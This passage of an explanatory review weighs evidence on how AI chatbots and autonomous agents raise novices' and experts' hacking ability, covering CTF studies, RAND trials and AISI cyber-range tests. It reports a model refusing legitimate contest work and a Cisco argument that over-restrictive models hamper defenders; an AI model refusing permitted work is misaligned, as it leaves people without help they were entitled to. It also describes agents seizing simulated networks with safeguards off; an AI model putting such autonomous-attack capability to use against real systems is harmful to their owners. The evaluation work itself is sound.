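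The experiment's design was also flawed because the stage with AI always came second. Novices may have done better in the second hour partly because they had just practiced for an hour. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and also mention problems that could have hidden a benefit. Some people may have been short of time by the second stage, and one participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because the researchers were watching. They conclude that the novices' improvement could be due to the model, chance or some bias they didn't measure.

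The quality of the model's advice seems a more likely reason for the weak result than refusals, since Meta gave participants an unmoderated version. One experienced participant found the model good at assessing possible next steps but poor at identifying the specific weakness to try. Such advice may help a beginner get oriented but is much less useful to an expert who already knows the general approach.

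The study may also have missed some onboarding uplift because volunteers had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, a text-based way of controlling a computer. The "novices" had therefore already got past one obstacle that a true beginner would face. An administrator at a small charity might have needed much more help at the start and got more out of the model.

Participants were poor judges of how much the model had helped them. Most of the novices felt they had learned faster with it, but how much people thought it had helped them reach their goals was almost uncorrelated with how much time they had saved. METR's programmers also mistakenly thought AI had sped them up.

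The only statistically significant survey finding about participants' attitudes to the model was a reduction in mental effort among novices. Novices who find the work less tiring may keep at it longer, which would fit RAND's idea of onboarding. But Meta's experiment gave every participant one hour, so it was unlikely to detect any effect of persistence.

### Why these results don't describe newer tools

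Human trials are slow compared with AI development. RAND's participants used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the results came out in May 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. A chat assistant based on a model that strong would presumably give a novice much better advice than GPT-5 did.

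The shift from chat assistants to agents is a bigger change, since agents don't depend on the novice to carry out each step. When RAND gave its challenges to a coding agent in April 2026, the agent solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost none of the human participants had solved.

The 18-point gain is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much AI helps novice attackers today, but chat assistants still matter. Sperisen and colleagues note that installing and running a coding agent can still be daunting for people without technical skills, though it is getting easier, partly because chatbots can help. In 2025, a novice who got started with a chatbot's help still had to carry out the rest of the attack alone, whereas now the chatbot can help the novice set up an agent that can do most of that work.

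## Do beginners catch up with experts in hacking competitions and reverse engineering?

With AI, beginners catch up with experts on some parts of security work, mainly where they lack knowledge that the model can supply. In open competitions, people who know a lot about security still tend to get the best results, and many beginners get little out of the same tools. Skill at using AI also seems to matter a good deal, and it varies among beginners.

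The studies below compare skill levels more fully than RAND's trial could, because they gave partial credit or used many puzzles of varying difficulty. But only one of them, an experiment on reverse engineering, assigned access to AI at random.

### Understanding a program without its source code

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Companies usually ship software in compiled form, which lacks most of the names and comments that would help a reader. Attackers reverse-engineer programs to find flaws they can exploit, while defenders do it to find those flaws first or to learn what a malicious program was built to steal. Both sides need the skill, so a gain in it doesn't automatically favor either.

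Basque, Doria and colleagues tested 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference. The experts averaged six years of reverse-engineering experience and the novices two, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used language models for this work. An IT administrator who has never looked inside a compiled program would know much less than these novices.

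Each participant studied two small programs, a network server and an encrypted file manager, and explained in writing how someone could get at a protected flag. Participants had AI help with only one of the programs, chosen at random. For that program, they could click on a function (a block of code) and have a language model summarize it, suggest clearer names or look for vulnerabilities. They could also type questions into a chat box. Nobody could run either program, so they had to work from the code alone.

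Two researchers graded each explanation out of 8. Participants earned one point for each of seven things they had understood, such as that a program encrypted its data, and an eighth point for a fully correct solution. The graders agreed on 98% of the points. Basque and colleagues then divided each score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate", so someone who earned 4 points in 80 minutes had a rate of 0.05.

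Novices averaged about 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a 98% increase based on the unrounded rates. With AI, their rate did not differ significantly from that of the experts, whether or not the experts had AI. The experts' rate rose only slightly with AI, and the rise could be due to chance.

"Expert level" probably overstates this result. In groups of 24, a moderate gap can easily fail to reach statistical significance. People who stop early can also have higher rates. Someone who earns 3 points in 30 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who solves the whole puzzle in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. So the matching rates don't show that novices understood as much of each program by the end.

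Results also varied widely around the average. Some novices with AI kept pace with the best experts, while others made almost no progress. In the AI sessions, novices were five of the ten people with the highest scoring rates and nine of the ten with the lowest. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02.

### Why the experts gained so little

The model was best at recognizing standard algorithms, such as common encryption methods. Its names for functions containing one were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people's names. For all other functions, its names were right 57% of the time and people's 65%, which was not a significant difference. An expert may recognize on sight a standard algorithm that a novice could spend half an hour puzzling over. AI therefore gave novices knowledge that many experts already had, much as the assistant in the customer support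 study passed on the best workers' habits.

With AI, experts got through some standard functions up to 2.4 times as fast. But they took at least three times as long on two functions the researchers had written for the test. Basque and colleagues think the experts spent the time they saved on the unfamiliar code, which left their overall rate about the same.

Participants who asked the model about a function when they first opened it, but not on later visits, had an average rate of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for all participants. The ten best performers asked about half as many questions per function as the ten worst. This doesn't prove that asking fewer questions helps, since confused people ask more.

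### False reports of flaws

AI did the most harm when people asked it to find vulnerabilities. Three participants described a nonexistent flaw in the server program because the model had suggested it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved. The false lead also made them think they were finished, and all three submitted a wrong solution early, according to a conference presentation by Basque and colleagues.

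The presentation reports three hallucinations, or invented claims, in 1,517 responses. This should not be read as the model's error rate, because the researchers found these cases in the final explanations. The count leaves out false reports that people spotted and dropped, and at least one expert mentioned such a report. Participants also used the vulnerability feature only 34 times, and three lasting false leads are a much larger share of 34 requests than of 1,517 responses.

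People who used this feature more also tended to score lower, although some may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

In this experiment, AI was better at explaining code than at finding flaws. That would be more useful to a junior analyst who has to explain a malicious program than to an attacker looking for a way in. But I wouldn't rely much on this comparison, because malware writers often disguise their code and the test programs contained no disguised code. The models, such as GPT-4o, were also from 2024 or earlier. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* cites reports that a newer Anthropic model found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in real software.

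### Two kinds of expertise in a live contest

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 contestants in a 24-hour university CTF. The organizers wrote 17 new challenges so the models could not have seen published solutions. Participants had a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers analyzed 2,299 messages from 38 of them. The study can show which people did well when everyone had the same tool, but it can't measure how much AI improved their performance because it had no comparison group without AI.

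Participants rated their own knowledge of CTF subjects. The researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges each person had already solved with AI, and counted more than five as high.

| CTF knowledge | AI experience | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 85% solved one challenge or none |
| Low | High | 64% reached middling or high scores, and 91% solved several challenges |
| High | Low | Two of three people solved one challenge or none |
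| High | High | Generally the highest scores |

The first two rows differ sharply, but the groups were small. The 64% and 91% would match 7 and 10 successes among 11 people, yet the study's participant counts seem to leave room for only three people with little CTF knowledge and much AI experience. Tang and colleagues may have grouped people differently for this comparison. Either way, the percentages show a rough pattern at best.

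The measure of AI experience also partly reflects security experience. Someone who has solved ten security challenges with AI has practiced security as well as writing prompts. Some of the apparent benefit of AI skill may therefore come from security practice that people left out when they rated their own knowledge.

### Answer shopping and dead ends

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and returned the output within 23 seconds. They almost never rejected a suggestion after reviewing it.

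Contestants at CSAW, an international student security competition, showed the same habit. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that they left most of the problem solving to the model in 29 of 48 conversations. Those conversations averaged fewer than two rounds, compared with about ten when the contestant and the model reasoned together. Another AI model classified the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked.

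Handing a whole challenge to the AI isn't always a mistake. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the stronger teams tended to do this early, probably to collect the easy points, and later broke harder challenges into smaller tasks. Weaker teams handed over more as the contest went on.

Some of the weakest teams resorted to what Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping", asking the AI to solve the same challenge again and again without giving it new information, hoping one answer would be right. This could work because a language model's answers vary by chance. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 67% of the time. But these contestants usually kept asking in the same conversation, which still contained the earlier wrong answers, so a false assumption in the first attempt could carry over to later ones.

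Tang and colleagues liken the appeal of answer shopping to a slot machine's, because each try takes little effort and might work. They report a success rate of 13% for the tactic, compared with 27% for novice AI users in general. However, an appendix defines the 13% as a failure rate, so it is unclear how well the tactic worked.

Beginners also got stuck in dead ends, which the researchers call "rabbit holes". A contestant would give the assistant too little information, it would propose an unsuitable approach, and the contestant would spend the rest of the conversation trying to make that approach work with its help. Someone with more security knowledge could supply the missing information. For example, one strong team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, when a beginner might have assumed that the connection was slow.

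The evidence on dead ends is limited, despite the number of messages. It comes mainly from a close reading of six conversations by an expert who had written the challenges.

### Why skill at using AI counts separately

People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a clear outcome, compared with 27% for those with less. They also ran into fewer AI errors. Novice AI users received 91% of the refusals, some of which were avoidable. For example, the AI refused one participant's request for a target's social security number, although the contest was legal and the target was part of a puzzle.

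The earlier model of workplace tasks shows how the two kinds of expertise could combine. Skill at using AI mainly raises the chance that the AI's answer is right, while security knowledge mainly raises the chance that the person notices a wrong answer and can solve the problem without the AI. Suppose the novice and expert are the same as in that model, and AI skill raises the share of right answers from 50% to 70%.

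| | Little AI skill | Much AI skill | Gain from AI skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little security knowledge | 52% | 71% | 19 points |
| Much security knowledge | 78% | 87% | 9 points |

In this invented example, skill at using AI helps the beginner about twice as much as the expert, because the beginner has few other skills to rely on. A beginner who uses AI well still performs worse than an expert who uses it poorly, but could reach that expert's level with a more reliable model.

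One of Tang and colleagues' participants had no experience in any CTF subject but solved several challenges by asking the assistant to explain concepts, then using the explanations to give it better tasks. The participant finished second among the contestants with no experience and reported that the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask. This approach is a better model for beginners than answer shopping, though a single success can't show how many of them could learn it.

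In Basque and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who had often used language models for reverse engineering did no better with AI than people who had not. The design of the tool probably explains much of this. Participants mostly clicked on buttons that sent prompts the researchers had written, and only 75 of the 1,517 requests went through the chat box, so prompting skill could make little difference. If this explanation is right, a well-designed tool could remove much of the disadvantage that inexperienced AI users had in the university contest.

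### Agents on the same challenges

Agents can remove even more of it because they write their own prompts. Tang and colleagues tested four agents on the 17 challenges, each with three of the Claude models that the human contestants could use. The best combination earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours in total and cost about $95 in computing.

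The researchers conclude that weak prompts and missing context, rather than the models' reasoning, often held the human teams back. This seems right, but the comparison also somewhat favored the agents, because they had up to three attempts at each challenge and the second-place result was the best of twelve combinations. The software around the model also mattered a great deal. Among agents using the same model, Sonnet 4.5, the best solved 12 challenges and the worst solved 3.

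Human expertise still improved the results. When the best agent's developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help, it solved two more, which would have put it in first place. In one case, the agent had used its whole budget trying to run a program that could not run on its system. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead. A beginner might not have known to suggest that.

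Xi and colleagues report a similar pattern from CSAW's main student contest in 2025, which had 16 challenges. The 17 teams that worked by chatting with a model solved 2.7 challenges on average, the two teams with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and the three teams that combined both methods solved 7.7. But only five teams used agents, which is too few to support a firm conclusion, and Xi and colleagues warn that the teams that built agents probably had more experience already. The averages also exclude teams that solved nothing.

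### Does AI hinder rookies?

The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The contest had 36 challenges and included both teams with AI agents and human-only teams. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams.

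| Teams, by final ranking | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.8 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Higher in the ranking, AI teams have a smaller advantage in how much they solve but a larger one in speed. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

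*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), a news article in IT Brief New Zealand, drew a harsher conclusion about beginners. Its headline is based mainly on one finding, that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. The article also says that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges.

A slower time doesn't necessarily mean that AI slowed any team down, because Hack The Box measured speed only among teams that solved a challenge. RAND's speed figures have the same problem. Suppose that without AI, two weak teams solve a challenge in four and six hours, a median of five, and two other teams fail. With AI, the first two take three and five hours, and the other two succeed in eight and ten. The median rises 30%, to six and a half hours, even though all four teams did better with AI.

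It is also possible that some weak teams did lose time. Hack The Box reports that they often got caught in unproductive loops, which sounds much like the dead ends in the university contest. The published figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they do show that "hinders" is the wrong word for teams that solved more challenges than their human-only counterparts.

Even the overall speed comparison is uncertain. Hack The Box's briefing reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security reports that they were marginally slower on average. The briefing uses medians, so if Help Net Security's figure is a mean, a few very slow AI teams might explain the difference.

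### What the NeuroGrid ratios can and can't show

Hack The Box sorted teams into "early career", "mid career" and "elite" tiers by their results, not their experience, so professionals who did badly could count as early-career and a talented student as elite. Its "early career" figure of 3.2 is the figure for all teams, including the best ones.

The ratios also make AI's advantage look largest on challenges that few people solve. Hack The Box calculated the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, and a much harder one 1% of the time against 0.2%. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, although AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall.

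Whether AI teams had a larger lead over human teams on the "very easy" or the "easy" challenges depends on the measure. On the "very easy" challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, a difference of about 24 points and a ratio of 2.2. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a smaller difference of about 14 points but a larger ratio of 3.4.

A ceiling effect probably explains part of the decline in the top 5%. If the best human teams solved 60% of the challenges, an AI team that solved all of them would solve only 1.67 times as many. The shrinking ratio is therefore only weak evidence that AI helps experts less.

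Self-selection is a larger problem, because teams chose whether to enter with AI. Those that did had to connect an agent to the contest's systems, which many beginners could not have done in 2025, so they may well have been more skilled or more motivated than the human-only teams. That difference could explain some of the 3.2-fold advantage.

It is also unclear how much the people in the AI teams contributed. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes finishing fifth among the AI teams without solving any challenge by hand. The human work was starting the agents, watching for when they stopped, and prompting them to try something else. Results like this show how well an agent performs, but very little about how much AI improves a beginner's performance.

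Hack The Box sells security training and recommends more training in both security and the use of AI, so it has a reason to stress that AI is not enough without skilled people. It claims that beginners show a "productivity illusion", in which they produce more without becoming more skilled. The illusion may exist, but the NeuroGrid contest isn't evidence of it, because a correct flag is a real success and nobody tested the contestants afterward without AI. The company did publish some results that fit its message less well, including the high solve rates of AI teams on easy challenges.

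### One novice over most of a year

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, describes a novice who succeeded, but slowly. She was one of the paper's two authors, a computer science student with six years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking contests. She used an AI agent on five challenges from a national competition, and the study compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same contest.

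She solved four of the five challenges, two faster than the average respondent and two slower. One of the slower ones took her seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8. The agent could not use a necessary tool properly on that challenge, so she had to do part of the work by hand. On every challenge she made more attempts than average but spent less time on each attempt. She had not solved the fifth challenge after 20 attempts and ten hours.

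One person can't represent novices, and some challenges had as few as four respondents. Many respondents also used AI, so the comparison was not purely with unassisted people. Still, the case shows how a beginner might solve more challenges and also look slower. Each attempt takes little effort with an agent, so a person who can't tell a good plan from a bad one can try many bad ones. She later reported that she could do beginner-level tasks without help, which suggests that she learned something.

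### Who gets faster?

The studies broadly agree that AI can help weaker performers get further and that security knowledge still helps on the hardest problems. They conflict most clearly on speed. In the reverse-engineering experiment, AI nearly doubled the novices' rate and hardly changed the experts'. In NeuroGrid, the top AI teams had by far the largest speed advantage over their human counterparts, and the weaker AI teams were slower than theirs.

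The results conflict partly because the researchers measured success differently. Basque and colleagues gave credit for partial understanding, so a novice who quickly recognized an encryption method scored better even without understanding the rest of the program. Hack The Box timed only complete solutions, so a team that got halfway quickly and then stalled would have a slow time or none.

The type of tool probably matters too. Experts who use AI only for summaries still have to read the difficult code themselves, while those with agents can work on several challenges at once and stop the attempts that are going nowhere. Beginners can start the same agents but are worse at deciding when to stop them. I think this is the most likely reason elite teams gained so much speed in NeuroGrid, but teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so unusually fast teams may have chosen to enter with it.

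If weaker users do solve more but take longer, the delay probably hurts defenders more than attackers. An amateur criminal can usually spend an extra evening on a break-in, but a junior analyst often has to respond quickly. Hack The Box cites a CrowdStrike estimate that criminals now take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they enter to others on the network.

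## What changes when an AI agent does the hacking itself?

An agent does most of the steps that novices failed at when they had only a chat assistant. On practice targets that nobody is defending, a novice with a good agent can probably now do about as well as an expert with the same agent. But real attacks involve work that these tests leave out, and developers restrict access to their strongest models.

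### What the agent takes over

A coding agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model operate a computer. The user types a goal and the model writes a command. The software runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses it to write the next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times without the user typing anything else.

With a chat assistant, the person has to work out what to ask, run the suggested command correctly, read any error message and tell the assistant the part that matters. Beginners in the university contest often made mistakes at these steps.

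Small chances of error add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges with a chatbot that always gives good advice, and that in each exchange a novice has a 3% chance of ruining the attempt and an expert a 0.5% chance. The novice finishes 22% of the time (0.97^50) and the expert 78% (0.995^50). These invented figures exaggerate the gap, because people can recover from most mistakes. But an agent removes this source of the gap, since neither person handles the exchanges.

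Persistence also matters less, because the user of an agent can leave it running overnight.

### RAND's retest

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the challenges from RAND's human trial. They ran it with two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage.

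The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. The researchers supervised the agent only lightly, stepping in when a process froze. Almost nobody in the human trial had completed the harder challenges.

If novices could get the same results, their uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 percentage points, compared with 18 points on the easiest chain in the human trial. Skill compression would also be complete, but as a ceiling effect. An expert might still get more out of the agent on harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs in general may be close to this ceiling.

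However, the retest included no novices. Researchers ran it, and they had already installed the agent and could presumably tell whether a process had frozen or was just slow. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That seems likely, given how little the researchers did, but the direct test would be to give novices a laptop and a goal and count how many get the agent working.

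One model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Some of the reported times and costs may therefore be lower than they would have been from a clean start. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning for defenders, since a system may be cheaper for an agent to break into if its owner never fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. A small business that only restarts an infected computer would face this risk.

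### How long a task can an agent finish?

RAND's two studies compare only two points in time. AISI has tracked many models on one set of tasks, using a measure called the time horizon. The method has three steps:

1. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
2. It runs a model on all the tasks and records how often the model succeeds at each length.
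3. It finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. A novice who gives it the right kind of task can expect a success rate of roughly 80% if the task would take an expert up to 16 minutes. An expert's own skill matters mainly on longer tasks.

That floor has risen quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

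These estimates have wide margins of error at the high end. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show where the model starts to fail. The tasks also test isolated skills, such as reverse engineering and attacking websites, rather than whole attacks.

### Buying a better result

AISI measured those trends under a tight computing limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers charge by the token. Agents do much better with a higher limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the time horizon of frontier agents at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours.

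Progress also looks faster with the larger token limit. The Decoder reports that the time horizon of recent models doubles every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. Even doubling every 50 days would multiply the time horizon more than 150-fold in a year, so extending this trend very far would be unwise.

Each attempt costs little. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over 5 points. At that rate, the next 5 points would require 100 million tokens and the 5 after that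 200 million.

A novice can therefore make up for some missing skill by raising the spending limit, which was hardly possible with a chatbot. Someone who doesn't understand why an attempt failed can pay for a longer one. This gets expensive on hard targets, and some runs that go wrong never succeed, however long they continue.

AISI also suggests that more computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds, and helps less when feedback is missing, late or unreliable. This fits the earlier guess that quick feedback favors attackers, since a defending agent that has to decide whether a strange login is innocent may have no way to check its answer.

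### From single puzzles to whole networks

At the start of 2026, AI agents still could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed's account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

AISI tests for this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Later models completed harder ranges and succeeded more often.

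| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

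A small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. So the newer version of Mythos Preview could have finished twice as often by cutting its failure rate per step from about 4% to 2%.

Zero Energy, the range in the last three rows, was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, without human help.

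The agents received a goal and no advice on how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents developed new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

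Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were much below 78%, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

### How realistic were the tests?

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network:

- **No active defenders:** The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the attack.
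- **Safeguards off:** AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them.
- **Extra starting access:** A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside.
- **A simpler network:** It had no real users and no cloud services, its software updates dated from before September 2026, and one of Windows's protections was off for technical reasons.

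The setup error probably doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. The error could still have made the whole range easier than AISI intended.

The Last Ones was even easier because it had no defensive tools, the attacker started with access to the network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

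The lack of active defenders makes these results hard to apply to a large bank, but it is fairly realistic for a small organization with no security staff to notice an alarm. The network may be less realistic for such organizations, since they often depend on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't include.

AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Its staff set up the computer the agents worked from and connected it to the target, so the tests show what the agents can do after someone has done that setup.

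### What does an expert still add?

Even with the same agent, an expert might do better than a novice at installing it, paying for it, choosing targets, avoiding detection or using whatever it obtains. The evidence is much better on some of these points than on others.

Installation may still stop some novices, though nobody seems to have measured how many. A person also has to get through it only once.

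Money looks like a small barrier to a single attack. The costs above range from under $20 for RAND's whole set of challenges to a few hundred dollars for a hardened network. They could add up for someone who attacks many organizations or relies on a model that usually fails. If a run costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, the attacker can expect to spend about $500 per success. An expert could spend less by recognizing hopeless runs and stopping them early.

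How skill affects the choice of targets is mostly conjecture, because the researchers supplied the target in all of these tests. An expert might know which kinds of company have both weak security and something worth stealing. A novice might instead point the agent at many companies, which takes little skill but produces more failures and more chances of getting caught.

There is better evidence on how well agents avoid detection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, cites an NCSC observation from March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents left warning signals when defenses were present and that their results varied a lot between runs.

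Newer models haven't clearly fixed this. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate skills and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The evasion score barely changed while the other two scores reached the maximum. It is a success rate on a set of exercises, so it doesn't mean that half of all attacks would go unnoticed. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Zero Energy results may look inconsistent with this because the two testers used different targets and probably meant different things by "hardened".

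If agents remain poor at evading detection, an expert could still have an advantage over a novice by telling an agent when to slow down or stop. This would matter only where someone is monitoring for attacks. How much it would help is conjecture, because none of these tests compared an expert and a novice directing the same agent against active defenders.

None of the tests covered what happens after the break-in. RAND's challenges ended with a flag, and Zero Energy ended when the agent had administrative control of the research systems. A criminal still has to find something valuable, sell it or demand a ransom, collect the money and avoid arrest. Agents may help with some of this, but a high score on a cyber range is weak evidence that they can.

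An invented example shows how much these other stages could matter. Suppose that the agent breaks into a suitable target 90% of the time, whoever uses it, and that the stages are independent.

| Stage | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the agent working | 60% | 95% |
| Picks a target worth attacking | 50% | 70% |
| Agent breaks in | 90% | 90% |
| Nobody stops the attack in time | 40% | 70% |
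| Makes money from the result | 20% | 60% |
| **All five** | **2%** | **25%** |

A cyber range would show no difference between these two people because it tests only the third stage, yet the expert succeeds more than eleven times as often. If nobody were watching the victim's network, and both attackers therefore had a 95% chance of getting through the fourth stage, the novice would succeed 5% of the time and the expert 34%. In this example, the lack of monitoring helps the novice proportionally more, since the novice's chance more than doubles while the expert's rises by about a third.

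### Who can use the strongest agents?

The strictest way for developers to limit access to a model is not to release it to the public. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, but an ordinary novice could not use it because Anthropic restricted access when it announced the model in April 2026.

That restriction kept the capability scarce for only a few months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in July that four publicly available closed-weight models had completed the same range. The testers had switched off safeguards that are present in the public versions, so the public could not necessarily get the same results.

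Refusals also limit the help attackers can get. OpenAI reports that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These were OpenAI's own test requests, so the figures don't show what share of real attackers either model would stop. The company also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

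Refusals can also hinder defenders, because checking your own network for weaknesses looks much like preparing to attack someone else's. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams during live incidents. Cisco has a commercial interest because it sells security products, but the problem is plausible. It may be worse for people who are new to AI, since they received most of the refusals in the university contest.

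### Open-weight models

Access limits don't work the same way for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor every user, ban people or withdraw the model later. How far these models trail the best private ones therefore matters a good deal to a novice attacker.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a more recent estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier private models. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown again.

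A single success can make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than it is. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, about three months after Mythos Preview, but in only one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, which puts it about five months behind by that measure.

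If the lag stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear around the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that the best private models made from April onward.

Open-weight models can also be cheap. At their developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three on this range, but a low price lets an attacker make many attempts against easy targets. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper and more efficient models.

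### Would a small organization's defender qualify?

A vetted-access program gives approved users a model the public can't use, or a version that refuses fewer security requests. The aim is to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders with access to the best private models.

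An IT administrator who handles security alongside other duties at a forty-person company could probably pass an identity check. He would have more trouble with a program that asked for proof of professional security work, since he may have no relevant job title, certificate or published research. A bank with a security team could also give a developer better assurance than he could that nobody will misuse the account.

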